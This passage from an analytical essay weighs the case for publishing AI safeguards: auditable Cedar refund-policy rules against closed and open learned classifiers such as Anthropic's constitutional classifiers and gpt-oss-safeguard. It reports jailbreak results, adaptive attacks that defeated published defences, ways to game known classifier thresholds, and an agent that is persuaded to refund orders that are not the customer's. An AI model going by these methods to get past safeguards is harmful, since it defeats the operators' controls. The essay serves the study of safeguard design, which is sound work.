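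The government also assumes that public code never includes certain details, such as passwords, keys, internal network addresses, administrators' entry points, and "security controls or thresholds" whose publication would materially help an attacker. Its Service Standard, which Eden quotes against the NHS, also allows teams to keep back code that protects against fraud. The government therefore keeps some of its controls secret even though it rejects secrecy as a general defence. This matters for AI safety controls because they contain many thresholds, which are among the details the government can withhold.

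The shop's rules show why publication might weaken some controls but not others. The shop can publish its $100 limit. Dishonest customers who read it will learn to ask for $99, but the shop had already decided to pay claims of that size without asking a human. Now suppose the shop also sends a customer's claims to staff after more than three in a month. Making that many claims isn't wrong in itself, only a rough sign of fraud, and the sign works only while dishonest customers don't know the threshold. Once they do, they will stop at three, and staff will instead investigate the honest customer who received four broken parcels.

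Hall and colleagues recognise this difficulty as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. They know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because people can read it. Kerckhoffs could ask for a cipher that stays secure after capture because all of a cipher's secrecy can be put into a replaceable key. The shop can change its number from three to four, but its choices are limited, and a patient customer can find the new number by making claims.

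## Whether the objection applies to learned safeguards

The case against obscurity comes from work on ciphers and ordinary programs, and some of it depends on facts about code that don't hold for a trained classifier or a trained refusal. Programmers can usually find a faulty line, fix it and send everyone the correction, and cipher designers can put everything secret into a key. The makers of learned safeguards can do neither, but like programmers and cipher designers, they can badly overrate their own work, and strangers can probe their systems from outside.

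### No small key

The shop's fraud classifier has no key in Kerckhoffs's sense. Its weights determine which messages it holds, so the part the shop most wants to hide is the design itself. If the weights leak, the shop can train a replacement. Unlike a new cipher key, which has nothing in common with the old one, a classifier trained on the same labelled examples will probably make many of the same mistakes.

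The threshold looks more like a key, since it is a single number that the shop can change in a minute, but it is a very weak key. The shop can't choose it at random, because the error rates depend on it. If the sensible values run from 0.70 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01, an attacker has only 21 to consider.

Publishing a learned safeguard can expose private training data, a problem ciphers don't have. Hall and colleagues observe that conventional security keeps a system's design mostly separate from the private data passing through it, so engineers can publish the design and still protect the data. A model's behaviour, however, comes from its training data. If the shop trained its classifier on real complaints, publishing them would expose its customers, and releasing only the weights, or even just answering queries, might still let outsiders recover some of the complaints. The shop may therefore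 have a good reason unrelated to fraud to keep its classifier closed.

### Repairs that close part of a flaw

If the shop had typed 1,000 instead of 100 in its Cedar rule, correcting the number would fix every case at once, and anyone who read the rule could see that it did. If the fraud classifier lets through false claims written in the style of a solicitor's letter, the shop can add 500 such letters to its training examples and retrain. The classifier will then hold most letters like those 500, but it may still pass some that differ slightly, and it may start to hold honest claims from customers who write formally. The flaw covers a range of possible messages, and nobody can specify exactly which ones.

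Anthropic had to repair a learned safeguard in June 2026. Its Claude Fable 5 model has closed classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and researchers at Amazon reported a way around them. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks close variants of the technique. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

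People can also disagree about whether a learned safeguard has a flaw. Anyone would agree that a login page that admits strangers is broken, but whether a classifier should have blocked a particular message is often a matter of judgement. Anthropic argued that the Amazon technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which the classifiers block as a precaution, and that much weaker models could do the same work. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a separate claim, made shortly after the launch, that the company also rejected. Anthropic has since published a detailed list of what these classifiers should and should not block, so outsiders can at least argue about specific cases.

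The case for openness can hold even when repairs are imperfect. Anderson's result, that openness helps attackers and testers equally and so cancels out, assumes that testers remove every flaw they find. If only half of their repairs work, attackers find flaws twice as fast, but this is true of both open and closed systems, so the result still holds. It fails if retraining opens new gaps as quickly as it closes old ones. Secrecy is then safer, because openness still helps attackers while the extra testing no longer improves the system.

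Learned safeguards have improved, which suggests that the repairs have a cumulative effect. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that government testers needed minutes to find a general bypass for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers could still bypass every system they tried.

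### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from all its users at once, and Fortune (2026) confirmed its return at the start of July. A company can't withdraw a model this way once it has released the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that developers can't control who uses an open-weight model or filter its inputs and outputs, and that users can change the weights to remove its safeguards.

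How much this matters depends on who runs the copy. If an open-weight model is trained to refuse, the person it is supposed to restrain has the file and can remove the refusal. Tampering is less of a problem for a classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard, because the shop runs the copy that does the screening, and a fraudster who alters another copy at home doesn't change the shop's. The fraudster can still use the home copy to practise getting past the classifier. If OpenAI releases an improved version and the shop installs it, the old copy helps the fraudster only to the extent that the new version shares its weaknesses.

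Even unrelated models sometimes share weaknesses. Nolan reports that attacks generated automatically on open models sometimes work against closed ones, perhaps because all large language models encode language in similar ways. Secrecy therefore protects a closed classifier less, since attackers can practise on somebody else's open model. A company that opens its classifier may also make other companies' classifiers less secure. OpenAI modelled gpt-oss-safeguard on its closed Safety Reasoner, so weaknesses could plausibly carry over between those two, but this is only an inference from how OpenAI built them.

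### The dispute over gpt-oss-safeguard

When OpenAI released the gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers in October 2025, David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Montreal institute Mila, told Nolan that openness "can help attackers as well as defenders". He expected the release to make it easier to develop ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards elsewhere.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, agreed that attackers would learn something, but thought determined ones would succeed anyway. He said colleagues had recently found, by accident, a method that bypassed all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. On this view, OpenAI gives attackers little help by releasing a classifier, and other developers get a tool that stops less determined people.

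*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), published that same month, gives Trager some support. The researchers defeated most of 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Trager's argument is weak in assuming that less determined people will stay that way. If one skilled person finds a bypass on a released copy and posts it, others can use it with very little effort.

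Vasilios Mavroudis, a principal research scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, expected that sharing how defences work would cause some short-term pain but then lead to defences that are "actually pretty hard to circumvent". This happened with ciphers. The record is less encouraging for image classifiers, which researchers have been attacking in public for over a decade. Nasr and colleagues report that other researchers regularly broke published defences with variants of simple, known attacks. One approach, generating fresh attacks throughout training, did make classifiers meaningfully more robust, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. Open research therefore produced real progress on image classifiers, though much less than Mavroudis hopes for with AI safeguards.

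John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told VentureBeat that safety is not a well-defined concept, that any safety standard reflects the priorities of the organisation behind it, and that an industry which adopted OpenAI's standard would risk "institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". Operators write their own policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, so OpenAI doesn't decide what they prohibit. But OpenAI's training affects how the model interprets a word like "harassment" in those policies, and most small operators will not have the means to retrain it. If the model were widely adopted, many operators would also share the same blind spots.

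Some people also questioned OpenAI's motives, since Anthropic's reputation for strong safeguards had been winning it business customers. Competition may explain why OpenAI released the models, but it doesn't affect whether they are safe to rely on.

### Weak tests and published targets

Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues studied had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Their developers had generally tested them on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks not adapted to the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each defence, used plenty of computing power, and ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of cases, one automated method succeeded in 69%, and the human participants between them succeeded in all of them.

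They conclude that no experiment of this sort can prove that a defence is robust. A tester can only show that their best efforts to break it failed. A reported bypass rate of 1% therefore means little to the shop unless it also knows who tested the defence, how long they spent and whether they knew what they were attacking.

Most of these defences had public descriptions, yet their makers were still overconfident. Publication did make it much easier for a capable team to correct them later. This roughly fits Raymond's "many eyes" argument, but the correction came only after people with unusual skills and a large computing budget took an interest.

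Goodhart's law also applies to published tests. A developer who knows the test set can train a safeguard until it passes, and Nasr and colleagues say that when a defence has little behind it except an almost perfect score on a public test, attackers often need less effort than usual to defeat it. They also ask developers not to treat the new attacks as a target. Users can aim at a published threshold too. If the shop announces that it holds messages scoring above 0.80, a fraudster with a copy of the classifier can revise a draft until it scores 0.79.

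Hall and colleagues don't think the risk of gaming means makers should hide their metrics. AI developers use metrics at every stage, from the first training run to the final guardrails, so outsiders will understand a system poorly if its description leaves the metrics out. Someone checking whether a classifier treats one group of customers unfairly needs to know what its maker optimised it for. The harm from gaming depends a great deal on which number the maker publishes. The shop could report that its classifier catches 80% of known fraud and wrongly holds 2% of honest customers, which would help customers judge it but help fraudsters very little. The exact threshold would be much more useful to a fraudster than to anyone else.

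### How much the weights help an attacker

The study by Nasr and colleagues doesn't measure the effect of secrecy, so it doesn't show that secrecy is either useless or essential. They worked with three levels of access: the complete model, queries that returned scores, and queries that returned only the final output. They used whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence, and they warn that the results are not comparable between defences. The attacks defeated Google's proprietary detector, Model Armor, as well as the open ones. Model Armor's weights were closed, but the attackers received its confidence scores, which a maker could withhold from ordinary users.

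One of the defences, MELON, allows a rough comparison because it relies on a hidden instruction that attackers supposedly don't know. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when attackers didn't know the design and 95% of the time when they knew it fully. Full knowledge therefore cut the share of attacks that failed from 24% to 5%, so most of the protection that MELON gave against these attacks came from secrecy. However, this is a single defence on a single underlying model, and the secret was its design, not its weights.

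*FrameShield* (2025) compares attacks with and without access to the weights of a learned detector that looks for abnormal events in video. As expected, the detector's performance dropped less when attackers could only send queries than when they had the weights. The weights may have given attackers less of an advantage against text safeguards in 2025 than they did for video, because attackers can alter a video by tiny amounts and use the weights to find the most effective alterations, but they have to change a sentence by whole words. Nasr and colleagues found that methods relying on the weights in this way were still unreliable against language models, and generally recommended methods that work on the text itself.

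A downloaded copy also lets an attacker practise unseen, which neither comparison covers. An online service can count failed attempts, slow them down and close accounts. These measures hardly matter if a bypass takes 50 attempts to find, but they could be the main obstacle if it takes 100,000.

### Anthropic's closed classifiers

The most detailed public results for a closed learned safeguard come from Anthropic, whose constitutional classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) published the written rules and the general training method in *Constitutional Classifiers*, but left out certain details "to preserve system security". They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions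 in a domain. Over an estimated 4,720 hours, no participant got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

One report that at first looked like a success depended on an ordinary programming error, which let the model continue briefly after the classifier had flagged its answer. Outsiders found the error without seeing the closed system's code.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version blocked more than 95% of a set of automated test attacks, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

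*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later Anthropic systems. The paper counts a bypass as high-risk if it gets adequately detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
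| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production system has the lowest rate, but a single bypass is very little evidence. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 bypasses on average and, if the attempts are independent, one or none about 12% of the time, so the gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the terms of the bounty between some of the tests.

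Bounty programmes can also miss weaknesses. None of the bounty hunters found a universal jailbreak for the system in the third row, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. SC Media reports that a private bounty on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers received 2,000 submissions but found no jailbreaks, while the testing firm Trajectory Labs took five days to get an older model with the same safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser.

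These results are good evidence that a closed learned safeguard can hold up well against people who only have query access. They don't show how much of that resistance comes from secrecy, because Anthropic has not published a test in which the attackers had the weights. It could run one privately by giving one team the weights and an equally skilled team only queries, then comparing how long each takes to get past the classifiers. A small difference would suggest that Anthropic could open the classifiers without weakening them much.

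Opening the production system would be hard, however, because its first stage is a *probe*, a small calculation that takes the main model's internal activity as input. Cunningham and colleagues published how the system combines its two scores for suspicious conversations, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on a separate classifier. But an outsider who had the probe would also need Claude's weights to run it. To give full access to this safety control, Anthropic would have to give full access to one of its main commercial products.

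### Guarded disclosure in biosecurity

Security researchers who find a flaw in someone's software usually tell the maker privately, wait for a fix and then publish. AI is shortening that wait. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic is cutting its deadline for flaws it reports to other developers from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports sent on 1 January 2027. Anthropic says it is doing this because other models will find the same flaws more and more often, and because models also help write the fixes. It will agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update and for flaws that can only be fixed by changing an internet standard.

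Weaknesses in learned safeguards often have more in common with those exceptions. Biosecurity researchers routinely deal with dangers that are slow to fix, and they are more guarded about disclosure. If someone works out how to make a virus more dangerous, nobody can protect the whole population within 30 days. Hall and colleagues cite Sam Marks, who drew on Jeff Kaufman's account of how the two fields differ. Marks asked whether biosecurity might be the better comparison for AI, mainly because AI flaws are also hard to fix. Hall and colleagues add that, under this comparison, AI would be more of a government responsibility than people now consider it.

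In its draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic already treats a jailbreak as less dangerous if it is kept confidential. A public technique gets the highest score for discoverability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Anthropic may also raise the overall rating if there is no fix in sight. Meanwhile, the company is speeding up the publication of code flaws. The two policies are consistent if jailbreaks are harder to fix than code flaws.

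Weaknesses in learned safeguards are certainly harder to fix when thousands of people have downloaded the weights, or when many models share the same weakness. The comparison is less convincing for a classifier on its maker's own servers, since Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier in under three weeks, within the company's new deadline for serious code flaws. Biosecurity norms also concern the details of particular dangers, so a company could follow them by withholding a working bypass and still publish its classifier's rules, error rates and test methods.

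Guarded disclosure also has a drawback for operators. If a researcher finds a weakness in gpt-oss-safeguard and tells only OpenAI, the shop will keep relying on the classifier when it could be sending more refunds to staff for review. Hall and colleagues expect that deciding whom to tell will be harder in AI than in ordinary security, because a flaw may affect the maker, the owners of the training data and the people described in it, and their interests can conflict.

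## What reading policy code can and cannot establish

Someone with access to policy code can often work out exactly which requests its rules permit, and sometimes prove it. Nobody can do this for a learned safeguard. But the proof covers only the rules, and whether the shop pays out money also depends on several other things.

### One rule and every possible request

Suppose the shop replaces its 30-day condition with a check on who owns the order:

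```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.amount <= 100 &&
  resource.owner == principal
};
```

The principal is the customer for whom the agent is acting, and the resource is the order. Cedar denies whatever no rule permits, so if this is the shop's only rule, reading it is enough to conclude that the engine will never approve a refund of more than $100 or a refund on somebody else's order. This also holds for customers who haven't signed up yet and for stories that nobody has yet told the agent to get a refund.

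An automated prover gets there by looking for an exception. To check the $100 limit, it searches for a request that meets the rule's two conditions and also breaks the limit:

amount ≤ 100 and owner = customer and amount > 100

No number is both at most 100 and more than 100, so no request can break the limit. An SMT solver does this search by checking whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions at once. If some can, the solver returns them, which gives the shop an example of a refund that breaks its limit.

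A person can check a single rule of this length without a solver, but a shop may have dozens. Cedar approves a request if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does, so one extra `permit` rule can undo a limit in another. Suppose a programmer testing the payment tool left behind a rule that permits any refund of exactly $7,777. Someone who reads only the original rule, which hasn't changed, will wrongly conclude that the limit still holds. The solver now searches for a request over $100 that matches either rule and returns $7,777.

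Testing would probably miss it. If the shop tries 1,000 random amounts between $1 and $1 million, it has about a 0.1% chance of hitting that one. A Cedar integer can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, so testing them all at a million per second would take almost 600,000 years. An outsider who can only query a closed rule engine always faces these limits.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tested a different rule-based control for agents on 60,000 generated cases, and the control wrongly allowed none of them. If those cases were a random sample of real requests, the true failure rate would very likely be below one in 20,000. That is a good result, but it would still allow up to 50 failures in a million requests, and the estimate may not hold for fraudsters, who don't choose their requests at random.

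### How Cedar makes proofs possible

In a general-purpose language such as Python, no tool can answer questions like these for every program. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that a policy language is harder to analyse the more it can express, so they kept theirs small enough to analyse. Cedar has no general loops, so every evaluation ends. Evaluating one rule doesn't affect the result of another, so the order of the rules makes no difference.

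The shop can also write a schema, which lists what the rules may refer to, such as an order's owner or a refund request's amount. A validator checks each rule against the schema. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error during evaluation. Suppose the shop adds a rule that forbids refunds on orders whose `fraud_hold` field is true, but its older orders have no such field. On an older order the forbid rule produces an error, Cedar skips it, and the refund goes through. Someone reading the rule as if it were English could easily expect Cedar to block the refund. The validator catches the mistake in advance, provided that the schema marks the field as optional.

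Another tool, the symbolic compiler, turns the rules into a formula for the solver. Amazon Web Services (AWS) promises that, with this translation, any property the analysis finds to hold will hold for every possible request, and any violation it reports can be caused by a real request. Cutler and colleagues designed the formulas so that the solver can always, in principle, reach an answer.

The same method can compare two versions of a policy. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, someone rewrites the rules of a to-do-list application in which interns may not create lists. The new version looks tidier, but the solver finds a request that only the old version allowed, in which an intern asks to see the lists they already own. An outsider who has checked one version of a policy can also use the solver to check whether the next version permits anything new.

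Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, ran analyses of this kind on eight sets of short example policies that Cedar's own developers had published to teach others. The solver typically took less than 40 milliseconds per query. In three of the sets, the tool found possible mistakes, where rules overlapped and made some of them redundant.

### Fifty refunds of $99

A customer asks for a $99 refund on the same order fifty times. Cedar evaluates each request separately and approves all fifty, so the shop pays out $4,950. The proof is still correct, because no single refund exceeded $100. The shop wanted to limit its total losses, but its rule limits only the size of each refund. This is a *specification gap*, a difference between a rule as written and what its author wanted. A second gap is that the rule doesn't compare the refund with the price, so a customer can get $99 back on a $20 order.

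The solver checks only what people ask it to check, so it won't reveal either gap unless someone asks the right question. A person reading the code may well notice that the rule contains no total. This is an advantage of openness, because customers of a closed system could find out only by requesting one refund after another.

Specification gaps can be large. Earlier researchers had written an 88-rule policy for the medical-records agent that Mondl and colleagues studied, and had turned 23 of the rules into code by hand. With that code in place, none of 300 test runs broke any of the 23 rules. Mondl and colleagues then used a language model to translate the policy into Cedar rules that covered more of it, and these would have blocked 167 of the same 300 runs. Some of those blocks may be unnecessary, because automatic translation can produce rules that are too strict. Even so, the agent's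 compliance with the 23 coded rules was weak evidence that it followed the other 65.

AWS has since released Dogwood, a language that can express the missing limit. It extends Cedar with conditions about past events, such as how often something has happened within a period or the total of a series of amounts (InfoQ, 2026). The shop could use it to cap each customer's refunds at $300 a month. However, InfoQ warns that if the total includes only completed payments, several requests that arrive together can all pass, because none of the others has been completed yet. Counting requests as they arrive avoids this, but a refund that fails for a technical reason may then count toward an honest customer's cap.

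The history a Dogwood rule can use also depends on what AWS calls the policy session. If the shop starts a new session with every chat, a monthly cap may cover only the current chat. Reading the richer rule correctly therefore takes more background knowledge than reading the simple one.

Small gaps are also easy to create. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a refund tool as its example and limits refunds to "$500 or less". A few lines later, the condition in the code is `amount < 500`, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The mismatch is harmless, but it appears in the official manual. Neither that rule nor the shop's has a lower bound, so both permit a refund of minus $80. A well-made payment tool would reject that request, but a badly made one might charge the customer's card. A solver could find the problem in a fraction of a second if someone thought to check whether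 the rule permits negative amounts.

### A false owner

The shop's software supplies the order's owner to Cedar with each request, and Cedar doesn't check it. If the software takes the owner's name from the order database, the agent can't affect it. If the software copies the name from the agent's own tool call, a customer who persuades the agent that an order is theirs will also get past the rule. The rule can look the same in both cases, because the shop's software fills in `resource.owner`.

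Torlak states that the proofs assume the data supplied to Cedar are complete and well formed, and that without this assumption nearly every interesting property can fail. Even well-formed data can be false, and then the proof is correct but useless. The meaning of the number 100 also depends on a fact outside the rule. If the payment tool counts in cents, the shop has set a limit of $1.

The problem can arise in AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. Its rules can use the customer's login details, which the agent can't invent, but the only other context AWS gives an ordinary rule is the values in the tool call. A rule could therefore compare a verified customer with an order owner that the agent had supplied itself.

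Rules about past events can help with this. In an example from AWS, an agent may transfer money only to an account number that a balance lookup returned within the past hour, so it can't use a number it made up. The shop could similarly require an earlier order lookup that returned both this order and this customer. An inspector would then have to judge how reliable the order database is, which is much better than having to judge how easily the agent is fooled.

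Some newer systems use a language model to supply the facts their rules depend on. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check an agent's rules in advance and ordinary software to apply them to each tool call. But some rules depend on facts such as whether a value came from an untrusted email, which a language model judges from the text. The model must choose from a fixed list of answers, which limits the damage a wrong answer can do. Still, the solver's proof covers only what happens after the model has answered. Someone inspecting such a system has to treat it as part policy code and part learned safeguard, because reading the rules doesn't show how often the model misjudges an email.

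### A tool that never consults the rule

Suppose the shop's agent also has a tool for issuing store credit, and a developer connected it without sending its requests through Cedar. The customer who couldn't get a $240 refund asks for $240 in credit and receives it. Cedar's default of denying everything doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to requests that reach the engine.

According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service checks all agent traffic that passes through its gateways. For complete protection, the operator has to make sure that no traffic bypasses them. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that no action can take effect outside the system without first passing their check. That is reasonable in a paper, but in practice someone has to make it true and keep it true whenever a developer adds a tool. One good method is to store the payment credentials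 in the gateway and never give them to the agent, so that a tool someone forgot to route through the gateway can't make payments.

To rule out this gap, an inspector therefore needs a list of the agent's tools and a list of everything that holds a payment credential, neither of which is in the policy file.

The rules can also override a default of denying everything. Mondl and colleagues publish a log of rule firings in which a rule called `default_allow` accounts for 219 allowed events. Judging by the name, their policy lists what is forbidden and allows the rest. That may be the only practical way to govern an agent with many harmless tasks, but it also permits any dangerous action that the policy's author forgot to list.

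A rule may also be switched on without blocking anything. AWS lets operators run a Dogwood policy in a log-only mode, which records what the policy would have decided and is useful for testing a new rule before enforcing it. The text of the rule is the same in both modes, so a customer who reads it on the shop's website can't tell whether it is being enforced.

### The software beneath the rule

The proofs about Cedar apply to a model of it written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Companies run a separate engine, written in Rust. According to *How We Built Cedar*, the developers check that the two agree by running both on millions of random inputs and comparing the results. The proofs therefore bear on the Rust engine only through testing, which can miss differences on inputs that weren't tried.

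Random comparison appears to be a good test. *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* (Shah, 2024) reports that it had exposed 25 bugs in Cedar, while failed proof attempts had exposed four. The developers were using an earlier model, written in another proof language, when they found these bugs. A team that relied on proofs alone would probably have missed most of the 25.

The tools that analyse policies need checking as well. Torlak reports almost 22,000 lines of proof for a model of about 2,200 lines, and the proofs revealed subtle mistakes in how the compiler simplified its formulas. The proofs still assume that the solver is correct. AWS uses a Rust copy of these analyses in its production service and compares it with the Lean version every day.

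Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, took this doubt much further in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the machine code that computers run. Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so Thompson's compiler also recognises when it is compiling a new version of itself and puts the same hidden behaviour into that version. Its author can then delete every trace from the source code, and new versions of the compiler will still add the backdoor, even though the source code of both programs is clean.

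Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect people who can't trust the tools that process it. In the shop's case, a rigged compiler could produce a Cedar engine that approves any refund for one particular account, even if the rule, the engine's source code and all the proofs are correct. David A. Wheeler later worked out a partial defence, which is to rebuild the suspect compiler from its source with the help of a second, unrelated compiler and check that the result is identical to the original. An ordinary bug or a stolen administrator password is much more likely to harm the shop than a rigged compiler, but someone who has read only the rule can't detect any of them. Such a reader also can't tell whether the shop is running the published version, which is a separate problem.

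### Readable rules written by AI

Companies no longer have to write Cedar by hand, because AWS offers to translate rules from English, with a warning that "precision is essential for security". Suppose the shop writes, "Customers can have refunds of up to $100." A language model could turn this into a rule that checks only whether the person has the customer role and whether the amount is at most 100. The rule would be valid Cedar and look sensible, but it would let any customer claim a refund on anybody's order.

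*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for catching such mistakes. A language model first splits the English requirements into small conditions, such as "the order belongs to the customer", and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects each one. From the approved conditions, the system calculates a floor, which is a set of requests the policy must allow. Where the requirements call for one, it also calculates a ceiling, which the policy must not go beyond. The model then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against these limits. If the policy fails, the model receives an instruction to tighten or loosen it, usually with a specific request that went wrong. The model normally has 20 attempts, and if all of them fail, the system returns no policy.

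Vatsa and colleagues compared this with asking the same model to write a policy directly. They took 316 requests and their correct decisions from requirements documents for three applications. Each method had to generate its own vocabulary of users, actions and records, and some requests couldn't be expressed in a method's vocabulary. The researchers scored the policies on the rest.

| Application | Requests | Direct: correct / expressible | AutoCedar: correct / expressible |
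|---|---|---|---|
| Course registration | 67 | 42 / 47 | 58 / 58 |
| Conference management | 41 | 16 / 17 | 31 / 31 |
| Healthcare | 208 | 51 / 189 | 179 / 181 |
| All | 316 | 109 / 253 | 268 / 270 |

Overall, AutoCedar was 99% correct and direct generation 43%, but these percentages cover different sets of requests. Counting every inexpressible request as a failure gives 85% and 34%. Most of the difference comes from the healthcare application, where the directly written policy used such broad categories that it could express nearly every request but lost the distinctions that mattered. On the other two applications, direct generation got 58 of 64 expressible requests right. Language models sometimes get a whole application badly wrong while producing a perfectly readable policy, but these results don't show that they usually get access rules wrong.

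A second test by Vatsa and colleagues is more informative about proofs. They prepared 200 cases, each with a correct policy that neither method could see, and this time supplied the vocabulary. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 for direct generation. AutoCedar didn't finish in three cases. In the other 19, its policy passed all of the solver's checks but was still wrong because the reviewer had approved a wrong target. Seventeen of those 19 policies allowed something they should have denied. Almost one in ten of the policies the solver certified were therefore wrong. The rate could be higher in practice, because a language model wrote this test's requirements from exact specifications, and ordinary company documents are much vaguer.

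A company would help outsiders by publishing the approved conditions, and the sentences they came from, along with the policy. AutoCedar keeps such a record, and a condition like "the order belongs to the customer" is easier to judge than a page of Cedar code. We don't know how well people would judge it, because Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers. They did show 14 people excerpts from the two kinds of policy, and in 82 of 98 answers they preferred AutoCedar's. This suggests that AutoCedar's policies make the important limits easier to see, but not that readers would notice a mistake in them.

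### How well people find flaws by reading

In 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

People seem to be much better at finding kinds of flaws they have seen before. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 participants, most of them software developers, to review a program for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security. For 80 participants, the code was vulnerable to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which a user types database commands into an ordinary form, and 52 of them found the flaw. For the other 66, the program let employees buy a negative number of holiday days, so that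 the company would pay them instead of charging them, and only 14 found the flaw. The two flaws may differ in ways other than familiarity, but both come from failing to check what the user enters, and the researchers chose both to be visible in the code shown.

The holiday program has the same flaw as the refund rule, which permits a refund of minus $80. The mistake is a missing condition, and nothing on the page draws attention to it, even in a rule of nine lines. Readers would presumably still be more likely to find it there than in the program, which had about 140 lines.

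Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability and invited them to look again. Of the 80 who had missed it, 60 still didn't find it. Asking people to think about security from the beginning had a much larger effect in a later experiment with 150 participants. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports that it made reviewers eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code. For a company that publishes its rules, a few readers looking for ways to cheat are probably more useful than the "many eyes" of curious readers.

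Even when reviewers notice a flaw, the programmers may not fix it. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, searched 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL and PHP, two widely used open-source projects, for security concerns. Developers tried to fix the problem in about 40% of cases. In roughly a third, they acknowledged it but didn't change the code under review, sometimes because they promised a separate fix and sometimes because they couldn't agree on one. In 6% to 9% of cases, the code was merged while the discussion was still unresolved. Public review at least lets outsiders see these open questions and decide whether to rely on the code anyway.

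### AI reviewers

AI systems can read far more code than people can. Vatsa and colleagues cite an update in which Anthropic says about fifty partners using Claude Mythos had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. But they point out that the bugs Anthropic describes in detail are mainly memory-handling errors. Such an error can crash a program, so a tool can confirm it without knowing what the programmer wanted. By contrast, nothing crashes if one customer can get a refund on another customer's order. This is a flaw only because the shop doesn't want it, and what the shop wants may not be written anywhere in the code.

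Vatsa and colleagues infer that mistakes in access rules often escape automated bug-finding. This is plausible, but they give no figure for how many of these mistakes AI reviewers miss, and the examples a company picks for a blog post are a poor guide to what its model can find. A capable model that read the refund rule would very likely flag negative amounts and repeated refunds. It couldn't determine whether the shop had decided to accept repeated refunds as good customer service, so someone at the shop would still have to answer that.

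The 19 wrong policies in the AutoCedar test are more direct evidence. AI reviewers checked the small conditions one by one against the English requirements, and in those cases still approved a wrong target, which the solver then enforced. An organization that uses one model to write its rules and another to approve them can publish a policy that is readable, consistent and formally verified before anyone there has checked that it is the policy they wanted.

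## What examining a learned safeguard can and cannot establish

Nobody can prove anything about the shop's fraud classifier comparable to the $100 limit in the shop's Cedar rule, even with all the classifier's weights. To judge how far to rely on a learned safeguard, people can test it, look at what happens inside it while it runs, retrain it, or examine its training data.

### Why nobody can read weights as rules

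A very crude classifier might add 0.5 to a message's score if it contains the word "supervisor", add 0.4 if it asks for more than $200, subtract 0.3 if the customer attached a photo, and hold any message that scores above 0.8. The amounts it adds and subtracts are weights, and anyone can read them. A customer who mentions a supervisor and asks for $240 scores 0.9 and has to wait, unless they attach a photo.

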